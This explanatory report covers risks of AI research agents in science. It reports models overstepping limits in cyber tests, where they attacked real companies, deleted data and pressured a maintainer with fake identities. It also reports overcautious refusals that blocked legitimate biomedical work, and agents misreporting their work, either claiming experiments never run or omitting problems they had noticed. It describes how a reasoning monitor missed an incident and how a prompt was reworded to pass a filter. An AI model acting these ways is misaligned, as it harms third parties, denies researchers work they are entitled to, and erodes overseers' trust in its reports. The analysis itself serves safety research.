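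Permission to read files can also let an agent take actions if those files contain credentials, such as passwords or digital keys. For example, an agent that finds the ordering system's password in a file can place orders, whatever its instructions are. It is safer to set limits in the ordering system itself, such as by giving the agent an account that can spend at most $200 a week and expires when the project ends.

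### Models that attacked real systems during tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner built the tests. Each prompt gave the model a fictional target and stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. No prompt specified which systems were off limits, and the models ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in the released versions.

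| Model | Outcome | Anthropic's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, and entered a security company's database | Disregarded strong evidence that the systems were real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Knew the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
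| Internal research model | Entered the accounts of unrelated third parties | Misread the evidence, then stopped once it recognised that the systems were real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet studied in the same depth |

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It now says it shouldn't have relied on what the models wrote to make such strong claims about what they believed. To test those statements, its researchers restarted the models partway through and changed the evidence in front of them. Stronger hints that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was much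 less likely to continue when it saw hints that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it carried on in most of the reruns.

Anthropic calls the two recurring problems recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always stated first, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% figure is hard to interpret.

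In August, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a separate case in its *Incident Report*, which covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained attempt to get malicious code into a public software project, in which it used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

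This time the internet access was deliberate, and the testers had switched off the developers' filters. Some prompts also contained mistakes that made the challenge look impossible to solve within its rules. These mistakes can't be the whole explanation, because agents sometimes went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed.

Experts disagree about what the UK case means. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Mitchell thinks that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, is more worried that agents from several developers chose routes nobody had authorised. Hobbhahn argues that the developers have a financial incentive worth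 billions of dollars to prevent this and still haven't managed it.

### From cyberattack tests to laboratories

These agents were assigned to attack a computer system rather than do laboratory research, and they ran without the usual filters, so the rates don't measure how often an agent that analyses gene data would exceed its permissions. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. It also searched about 481 million internal transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no other incident as severe. This is somewhat reassuring, although presumably few of those runs gave the agent a real system to attack.

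Some of the causes could easily occur in a laboratory, however. Opus 4.7 had internet access despite a statement that there was none, and it treated a real company as a permitted target because the name matched and the company was reachable over the network. A research agent could make the same mistake with two similarly named patient studies on a shared drive. Impossible tasks are also common in research, and the chemistry agents in *Crucible* nearly always submitted a molecule when no molecule could meet the requirements. With more access, an agent given an impossible task might look for materials or data it has no right to use.

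The incidents also expose a weakness in monitoring. When Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught them, those that block actions as they happen did well. A newer monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it concluded from the reasoning that nothing real was at stake. A supervisor who reads only an agent's explanation for an unusual order could make the same mistake; the order itself and the account that placed it are better evidence.

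### Requests that could help someone cause harm

An agent can also stay within its permissions and still help someone it shouldn't. In biology and chemistry, evaluators assess this risk mainly with capability tests and refusal tests. Capability tests measure how much a model could add to what a malicious person could already do, which developers call uplift. Refusal tests measure how often a model declines harmful requests, including requests disguised to get past its safeguards. A model can do badly on a refusal test without being dangerous if its answers are useless or easy to find elsewhere.

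*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on refusal and other aspects of safety. Nearly all the models did well on established categories such as hate speech, but the risks were much higher in scientific subjects. Several models released specialised knowledge when a harmful request looked like an academic question. The scores are out of date, since the models date from February 2026 or earlier. But the disguise still works for the same reason, which is that a dangerous request and a legitimate one can use the same words. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

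Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5 could significantly help a malicious user in biology, so it released the model in June with almost all biology questions blocked. A classifier, a smaller AI system that looks for risky requests and outputs, sent these questions to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards for all subjects together triggered in less than 5% of sessions. However, a biologist would have triggered them constantly and a programmer hardly ever.

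In August, a retrained classifier cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Health and teaching questions benefited most. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

The current approach to dangerous requests depends on who is asking as well as on the question. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations in biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through a Life Sciences Verification Program.

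Vetting has its own drawbacks. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that users of the model must, by default, let the company keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, which a hospital's agreement with its patients may not allow. Researchers in some fields also have little reason to apply. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work by agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to the safeguards.

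### What the safeguards cost legitimate research

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) measured how much safeguards limited the model in July, before Anthropic loosened them. Fable 5 refused between 8% and 99.4% of the questions on each of eight benchmarks. The table shows three of these benchmarks, and its last column gives the best score among GPT-5 and two older Claude models, which refused almost no questions.

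| Benchmark | Refused | Correct, all questions | Correct, answered questions | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing questions (MedQA) | 17% | 80% | 97% | 96% |
| Questions about paper abstracts (PubMedQA) | 20% | 65% | 81% | 77% |
| Specialist exams (MedXpertQA) | 12% | 58% | 66% | 55% |

The fourth column leaves out the questions that Fable 5 refused, so it could overstate the model's accuracy if those were the harder ones. That is unlikely for the licensing questions, because all three other models correctly answered 215 of the 258 that Fable 5 refused or got wrong. On the specialist exams, the other models also missed most of the questions that Fable 5 missed, so its lead there is less certain.

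Most of the refused questions were the kind a researcher asks. On the licensing exam, 92% of the refused questions came from the part on basic science, compared with 45% of the answered ones. On a benchmark of rare diseases, Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. No weaker model took over in this study either. The software interface returned only a refusal, which would leave an agent stuck partway through its work.

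Handing refused tasks to a weaker model gets them done but may remove the advantage of using the stronger one. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on life-science tasks built on public data. Because of refusals, Fable 5 completed only 63% of the tasks on checking data, 57% of those on verifying an analysis and 9% of those on forming hypotheses. When the researchers filled the gaps with Claude Opus 5's results, the combined score was 74.9 out of 100, compared with 75.6 for Opus 5 alone. A laboratory that hands over tasks this way should record which model did each step, since the two may make different mistakes.

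Refusals even affected research on causal reasoning. For the hard exam in CausalDS, Leban and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.1 to estimate an effect in each of 686 candidate stories. It refused 67 of them (about 10%) on safety grounds, although all the stories were synthetic. The researchers dropped those stories from the exam, so Fable 5.1's score doesn't reflect its refusals. If the refused stories were mostly about medicine or biology, the exam tests all twelve models less on those subjects.

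In ACED, a content filter rejected the prompts for the set of causal questions when Chen and colleagues tried them on Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, apparently because of the form of the request. For these two models, the team deleted an instruction to write out reasoning before each action and moved some other instructions to a different part of the prompt, so the comparison with the other models is slightly uneven.

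The benefit is much harder to count, because nobody knows how many attacks the safeguards have prevented. Suppose that blocking a harmless request costs a scientist $100 and answering a dangerous one causes $1 billion of damage. Blocking is then cheaper whenever the chance of danger is above about 1 in 10 million, which would justify blocking almost any question about a virus. But if only one dangerous answer in 10,000 leads to an attack that wouldn't have happened otherwise, the average damage per dangerous answer falls to $100,000 and the threshold rises to about 1 in 1,000. Broad blocking, which made sense under the first assumption, then looks excessive. Vetting users is attractive under either assumption, because it lowers the chance of danger without changing what a legitimate laboratory can ask.

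### What scientists want to keep in their own hands

Scientists have other worries about agents besides weapons. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that builds research agents, interviewed 17 natural, applied and social scientists. *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, which the institute published in November 2026, groups their concerns under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency.

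Many researchers were happy to delegate work on large datasets, programming, documentation and administration. Several said they would check an agent's answers against the original publications. They worried about confident answers with subtle errors, and about tools that retrieve only studies supporting a favoured hypothesis. Ai2 concludes that researchers may also need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the method they asked for and which files it opened. Even a correct result may be unusable if the agent read confidential data without authorisation.

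Some researchers also wanted to protect their own skills. An early-career biologist limited their use of AI while learning techniques they would teach to future students. Another researcher doubted that a correct result was enough if the researcher had learned nothing from it. This also matters for safety, because a scientist who never learns a technique can't tell when an agent has used it badly. The sample was seventeen people from an existing network of contacts, so we can't tell from it how common these views are, but the views are a good guide to what to test. For example, Ai2 proposes that tests of programming agents check whether an agent opens files outside its permitted scope.

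### When approval is a real check

In the UK case, the maintainer who refused the malicious code was a good check because they knew the project, could read the code itself as well as the agent's description of it, and lost nothing by refusing. AISI warns that the margin of safety was sometimes narrow, because the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

Reviewing an agent's requests can become a formality when there are too many of them. If an agent sends 480 requests in an eight-hour day, a reviewer has one minute for each. Suppose only 40 of them spend real money, affect patients or can't be undone. If fixed limits handle the other 440 without review, the reviewer has 12 minutes for each of the 40.

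A laboratory can test whether a reviewer is paying attention by planting a few requests that it knows to be wrong, with a safeguard that prevents anyone from carrying them out, and counting how many the reviewer stops. A high rate of correct approvals isn't enough evidence, because if 99% of the requests are fine, someone who approves everything without looking is right 99% of the time.

More time doesn't help a reviewer who lacks the necessary knowledge. A chemist may see at once that two reagents are incompatible but miss that a statistical model adjusts for a collider. Even an expert would find the 70°C batch easier to judge if the request included the original records and the rival explanations.

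The agent's summary doesn't replace those records. Huang and colleagues found that agents often recognised a problem with the data and then left it out of their conclusions. A reviewer who reads only the conclusion could approve it without knowing that the agent had noticed the problem.

### Who answers for the work

In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Pennock (2026) argues that an agent can't be an author, because nobody can hold it morally responsible for its contribution. Pennock also objects to calling agents "scientists". Scientists who use an agent have a duty as authors to oversee it carefully, disclose accurately what it did, and answer questions from other scientists and the public.

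One possible objection to listing only humans as authors is that authorship also records who did the work. The list is misleading if an agent had the idea, ran the analysis and wrote the draft. A statement of contributions, which is roughly what the duty of disclosure requires, can correct this without making the agent an author. Another objection is that human authors often can't answer for a whole paper either, as in physics collaborations with thousands of members. But in those cases somebody can answer for each part, whereas nobody can answer for an agent's analysis if no person understood it.

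A company could also sign for its agent. Companies can correct a paper or pay compensation, so the argument from responsibility doesn't rule them out as clearly as it rules out the agent. But the developer of a general-purpose model usually knows nothing about the particular study. Pennock's argument also implies that a scientist who can't oversee an agent's work has reason to delegate less of it.

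The main rules in force at the start of 2026 also put the responsibility on people. Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. Since 2023, these have required authors to disclose any use of chatbots and have barred listing chatbots as authors, because a chatbot can't be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. In September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health, a major funder of medical research, stopped accepting applications substantially developed by AI and limited each lead researcher to six applications a year.

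US research misconduct rules, which cover work funded by the Public Health Service, may be stricter. They treat fabricated results as misconduct if a person reports them intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, but not if the person made an honest error. Recklessness includes indifference to a known risk of fabrication. Researchers now know that agents sometimes report experiments they never ran, so a scientist who publishes an agent's results without checking them at all may find it hard to claim honest error.

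US regulations require each laboratory safety study behind a new drug to have a study director, a qualified person with overall responsibility for how the study is done. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration published non-binding draft guidance on AI that produces evidence for the agency's decisions about drugs. Under the draft, companies would define what the model is for, assess the risk of a wrong output and show that the model is credible for that purpose. The draft doesn't cover drug discovery, so it wouldn't apply to an agent that only proposes a drug, as Robin did with ripasudil, but it would apply to one that analysed the safety data from a trial of the drug.
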